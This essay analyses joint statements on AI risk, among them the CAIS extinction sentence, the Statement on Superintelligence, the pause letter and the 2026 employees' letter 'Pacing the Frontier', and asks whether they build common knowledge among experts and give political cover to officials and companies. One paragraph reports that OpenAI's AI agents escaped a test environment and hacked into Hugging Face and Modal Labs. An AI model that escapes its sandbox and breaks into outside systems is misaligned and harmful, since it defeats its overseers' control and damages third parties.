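In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence set off an argument about whether people should endorse a principle before anyone has worked out a policy. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Mowshowitz, who signed it, Ball objected that any workable version of the proposed ban "would not feel nice to sign". He did not see how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his conclusion that a ban would require a "sanctioned venue and institution" for the work, run by governments that already have armies and police. This sounded to Ball like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

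The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can start with a vague statement of values, which makes it common knowledge that they care, and then come up with specific plans. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about what a ban would look like and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball accepted an analogy with the abolition of slavery and said that he would have kept quiet about a text that just said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to a ban that lasts until somebody proves safety, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed, because he had imagined that the drafters included the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban. If Ball was right about himself, softening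 the demand made it less acceptable to one of the people the drafters might have hoped to win over.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared the statement to calls for a ban on child labour, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. He preferred practical, incremental work. Tegmark's comparison supports Alexander's point that people can make a shared objection public before they have a law to propose. But it doesn't show that they will still agree when they see the law, which Ball doubted.

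The two men continued in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball worried that a ban would in practice mean allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7. After that, he said, only an approved group could research whether such systems were safe, which would create a monopoly or "a global governmental cartel". Tegmark thought the law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system was safe enough, as drug makers do with clinical trials. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban. He also feared that established industries would use any such regulator to block useful technology, for instance by insisting that no model may cause job losses.

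Mowshowitz instead thinks the statement forbids only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. If the critics are right that superintelligence is years away, such a rule would barely affect AI development in the meantime. More than 32,000 people had signed when he wrote this, and we don't know how many of them had his reading in mind, or Tegmark's. On either reading, nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions without first making a strong case that it is safe. Signatories can reasonably treat that requirement as common knowledge, and it rules out much more than the CAIS sentence does.

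Ball signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. He had announced in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. His signature fits his earlier position, since the employees who signed it ask for tools, not for a prohibition that someone must later prove is safe to lift. A change of mind or of employer would also explain his signature, and the signature alone does not show which explanation is correct.

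### Evidence about knowledge and about attention

At least one prominent signatory gives common knowledge as a reason for signing. On the *Pacing the Frontier* site, John Schulman wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A "possible need" is a weak claim, and about as much as the statement's wording can support. His comment is good evidence of why he signed, but he could not yet know whether the statement would have that effect.

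Most of the evidence people cite against such statements concerns public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when CAIS published its statement, but remained extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The paper acknowledges that search data are volatile and a limited proxy for how much the public cares.

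They also tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. For jobs and children, warnings about tangible risks worked better than appeals to consensus or to what other people were doing.

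These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to mobilise the public with warnings of extinction, but they have little bearing on whether researchers learned about one another's views. An engineer who learns from the CAIS list that a respected colleague is worried has no particular reason to search for "AI extinction" online. The weak effect of appeals to consensus is more relevant, but the respondents read those messages alone in an online survey, much as some of the Mexican villagers heard the soap opera alone at home.

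A direct test would be to survey AI researchers before and after a statement appears, asking how many of their colleagues they think are worried and what number they think those colleagues would guess. Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask these questions, and the polls on the CAIS sentence measured people's own opinions. The case that joint statements create useful common knowledge among experts therefore rests on the logic of the example, on experiments in other settings and on what signatories say about their motives. This evidence makes the effect plausible but does not show how large it is.

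### Whether it fades

Everyone can still look up who signed the CAIS statement in May 2023, but it is less clear that the signatories still believe it. Mowshowitz, who thinks many people's views on AI risk have become much worse since then, suggested in 2025 that it would be interesting to ask the signatories to reaffirm it.

Schulman, Dario Amodei, Wojciech Zaremba, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed both the Center for AI Safety's statement and the later employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Three of the five had changed jobs by then. Schulman had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, while Dragan and Song, whom CAIS had listed as Berkeley professors, signed in 2026 as vice-presidents at Google and Meta. Their second signatures are recent evidence of concern from people who now have different employers to consider. But *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention extinction, so it does not renew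 the original claim. Hinton did renew that claim in his remark to the BBC, which also included a number.

If CAIS asked everyone who signed its 2023 statement to sign the same sentence again, readers could also learn from the refusals by comparing the two lists. But a missing name would be hard to interpret, because the person might have changed their mind, followed a lawyer's advice or not read the email. Organisers who suspect that many people would decline also have a reason not to ask, since a shorter second list would make the apparent loss of support common knowledge.

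## Political cover for officials, scientists and companies

A minister may want to pay for tests of dangerous AI abilities but hold back because colleagues will laugh at the reason. If several hundred AI scientists sign a sentence giving the same reason, the minister can cite them. Political cover is a public fact, such as this signed sentence, that makes it easier for a decision-maker to do something contestable. It differs from pressure, which makes it harder to do nothing, as when voters threaten to punish a government that ignores a danger, and from persuasion, which changes what the decision-maker believes.

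In a simple model, the minister acts if b + p > c, where b is the good the minister expects from acting, p is the blame for doing nothing and c is the blame for acting. Persuasion raises b, pressure raises p and cover lowers c. Suppose b is 5, p is 1 and c is 8. The minister does nothing. If a statement lowers c to 5, the minister acts without being more convinced or under more pressure. Cover mainly helps people who already want to act, because a minister who saw no good in the tests (b = 0) would still do nothing.

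A statement lowers c only if the minister's critics know about it, so cover depends on something close to common knowledge. The critics also have to respect some of the signatories. When the minister announces the tests and cites the statement, a critic who calls the fear absurd is also calling Geoffrey Hinton absurd. If the tests waste money, the minister can share the blame with the experts.

A broadly worded statement gives political cover for many actions. Calling AI risk "a global priority" can justify a testing programme, a summit, a research grant or a speech. It can also justify doing nothing new, because a minister accused of neglect can endorse the sentence and point to work already under way. The signatures that lower c can then lower p as well. A demand for mandatory audits gives cover for little except audits, but a minister who wants audits needs that demand, because the CAIS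 sentence shows that experts are worried but not that they want audits.

### Washington and London in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on training large new models. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) reported that Jean-Pierre laughed when Doocy asked whether "literally everyone on Earth will die".

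On 30 May 2023, the day CAIS published its statement, a reporter asked White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war. She did not answer yes or no, according to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that Biden and the vice-president had already told company heads to make sure their products were safe before release. She also described the letter as coming "from Elon Musk and CEOs", apparently confusing it with the pause letter of March, which Musk had signed.

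The next day another reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the warning seriously. Its spokesman, John Kirby, replied, "we're taking this extremely seriously", and said they had done so since coming into office, according to the White House transcript. On 1 June, Biden told Air Force graduates that he had met eight leading AI scientists and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning" (Musto, 2023, *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*). He attributed the worry to the scientists he had met, not to the statement.

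Two months after Jean-Pierre laughed, officials were answering questions about extinction seriously, as one would expect if the statement had given them cover. But Doocy's more lurid wording in March and Biden's meeting with the heads of several AI companies in early May could also explain the change. Jean-Pierre and Kirby announced nothing new, and both pointed to earlier work, which is the easiest way to use a broad statement as cover for inaction.

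The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded more warmly. He shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He had already begun to change his position. The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* (2023) reported a harder tone on 19 May. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they discussed existential threats among other risks, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). All three men signed the CAIS statement, published six days later. The statement did not immediately change British policy either, since Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch" on 31 May.

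The clearest use of the statement as cover came on 26 October, when Sunak (2023) quoted it in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He conceded that some experts thought such a catastrophe would never happen, but argued that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of the risks. He then announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and defended inviting China to the coming summit at Bletchley Park, a decision he knew some people would oppose.

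In the same speech, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". This did not contradict the statement, because its signatories had not asked for regulation. The speech shows that he found the signatories' names useful, but not that he needed them. He also argued that AI companies should not mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and he could have defended the institute on those grounds alone.

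### The Beijing dialogue and Chinese policy

The senior Chinese officials who met the IDAIS scientists in Beijing in March 2024 "expressed enthusiasm" about their statement, according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The report does not name the officials or mention any promise from them, and organisers have a reason to describe a meeting as a success. The officials' approval may have mattered more to the Chinese scientists, since it is presumably safer for a professor in Beijing to talk about AI escaping human control after senior officials have welcomed a statement about it.

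Chinese official language moved in the scientists' direction over the next two years. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the Third Plenum, a 2024 meeting of the Communist Party's leadership, called for oversight of AI safety. In January 2025 a national standards body published a draft list of possible standards that included loss of control. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum* notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. However, it considers Xi's explicit reference to "loss of control" new.

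Some of this language predates the IDAIS dialogues, so they cannot be credited with all of it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from Yudkowsky's institute, quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The first IDAIS meeting was three months later. That July, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also warned the council that AI could cause human extinction. Yi had signed the CAIS statement, and may have found it easier to say this after hundreds of others had signed too. But he was evidently willing to speak before that statement existed, because he had also signed the pause letter.

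Two participants in the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, have since gained official positions helping to lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, calls its creation a significant victory for a group of Chinese thinkers who had long warned of catastrophic risks. But Carnegie thinks the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in global AI governance. That ambition was also evident in July 2026, when 29 nations agreed to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as DW reported. If Carnegie is right, the government needed respected scientists to represent it abroad, and Yao and Xue would have been useful even without the red lines.

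Xi's language has not settled what regulators do, either. After the same conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities were still mainly concerned with information security and the content AI produces. It judged proposals about loss of control "unlikely to gain traction" and saw more room for work against people who misuse AI in cyberattacks or to make biological and chemical weapons. The IDAIS participants had chosen a similar subject for their London meeting that April, and may have reached the same judgement about what governments would accept.

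Supporters of IDAIS often cite the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called for such meetings in a 1955 manifesto, and about thirty scientists attended the first one, in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years later. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and notes that they won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But governments had their own reasons for these treaties. They concluded the test ban in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis showed them how close nuclear war could be.

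Even if Gardels is right about its influence, Pugwash is a better precedent for repeated meetings than for signed statements. Scientists who meet for years can get to know officials, work out how to verify a treaty and pass ideas between governments that distrust each other. IDAIS could do some of this.

### After *Pacing the Frontier*

Company leaders endorsed the employees' letter of July 2026 almost immediately. Dario Amodei signed it, according to Nolan. The day after it was published, Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported.

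The letter can hardly have persuaded OpenAI or Anthropic, since OpenAI had helped to write it and Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. It may have helped them repeat in public what they already believed. Their leaders also gave employees cover, since signing is safer when the chief executive has signed too. Some employees then went much further than the shared text. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He also thought the letter was probably close to the best possible for its level of consensus.

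Other events would have pushed politicians and companies towards action even without the letter. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos had found security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. The Trump administration began to control the release of advanced models, suspending two of Anthropic's for several weeks and forcing OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Axios reports that it led OpenAI to pause its model training.

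In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The title suggests that the employees' verb, "pace", had caught on, but the essay's proposals are far more specific than the employees' letter.

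David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Any political cover that comes from the regulated industry is open to this charge. An official who fears looking subservient to the big AI companies may find a proposal harder to defend once those companies' leaders have endorsed it, which would raise c.

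Members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to the letter's subject, since it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Because all three go well beyond a request for international work on tools, their sponsors can cite the signatories' fears but can't claim that the signatories agreed to these remedies.

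### Companies that sign and keep building

Some critics think companies get most of the political cover. An executive who signs a warning looks responsible without having to change anything. As early as 2023, Meyer suspected that company leaders liked the CAIS statement because it left their options open.

Their later positions on legislation partly support him. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic had asked for changes that softened the bill, and Amodei then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Altman and Amodei had signed the same sentence about extinction, and neither company's position contradicted it.

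Companies reply that none of them can slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* makes this argument too, citing "intense competitive pressure". If this is true, a statement can do little for a cautious company, because it makes slowing down less embarrassing but does not reduce the business lost. A joint slowdown could also expose companies to antitrust law. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, therefore proposes a formal industry agreement with narrow antitrust exemptions.

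The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving regards the claim that nobody can act alone as itself an excuse. In a passage Mowshowitz also reprints, he argues that the situation is now so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, and that one company's decision to stop would make it easier for others. Anthropic has since taken a small step by itself. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

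Defenders of joint statements answer that others can later hold signers to what they signed. Senator Bernie Sanders tried this in August 2026, in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that Mowshowitz reproduces in full. He reminded them that their own top scientists had warned of AI development accelerating beyond human understanding or control. He also quoted a promise from each company and told them to "stand by your words". Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI had each said they would stop development if AI reached a "critical" level of risk or capability without adequate safeguards.

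The companies' promises were more useful to Sanders than the joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Each promise contained a condition and a consequence, so he could argue that the condition had been met and demand the consequence. He could take only the warning from the joint statement, and he had to stretch its request for tools into a call for "a pause button". He did not get the pause he wanted. OpenAI applied its "critical" safeguards to its new model, Astra, but Mowshowitz reports that Altman still intended to release it soon.

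Sanders would have found even less to use in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to allow outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). A company can keep the first promise without any outside testing if it never considers such testing appropriate. The promise of alerts is firmer, since a signatory that hid a major incident would be in obvious breach. Anthropic signed the testing clause in the same month that Amodei asked for a law to make outside testing compulsory, so it was clearly willing to accept more. Even with the soft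 wording, the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out.

### The pause letter and why people signed it

The open letter of March 2023 was much more specific than the Paris Call, since it called for a six-month pause on training all systems more powerful than GPT-4. One would expect its signatories to have wanted that pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories about this for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

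Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause, and several did not think it was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of it described. They signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to take more care.

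This complicates the case for specific wording. Readers can learn more about signatories from a precise demand only if people refuse to sign demands they disagree with, and many of these people signed anyway. The sample is small, and about three-quarters of those contacted did not contribute. The interviews also followed weeks of public argument over the letter, which gave signatories a reason to distance themselves from its least popular demand. Even so, anyone who read Vardi's signature as support for the text would be mistaken.

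Peter Reiner, a signatory and professor who works on the ethics of neuroscience, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He thought companies had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would let researchers or ethicists stop them. The two disagree partly about what the developers wanted, and cover could help only those who were willing to slow down.

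The letter may also have harmed other people who warned about AI. Mowshowitz complains that opponents held it against them for years. He did not sign it, but was at first glad that it existed. By October 2025 he thought he had been wrong to welcome it, and that it had weakened the CAIS statement too. If he is right, a specific demand can take political cover away from people who did not make it. Jean-Pierre's mention of Musk on the day of the CAIS statement shows how easily people could confuse the two texts.

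This is his own judgement, and he gives no count of such attacks. The letter may also have helped the later CAIS statement. Perilli thought nothing else could have attracted as much attention from the press and regulators. An official could also refuse a six-month pause and still endorse the CAIS statement, so the letter's demand may have made the statement look moderate.
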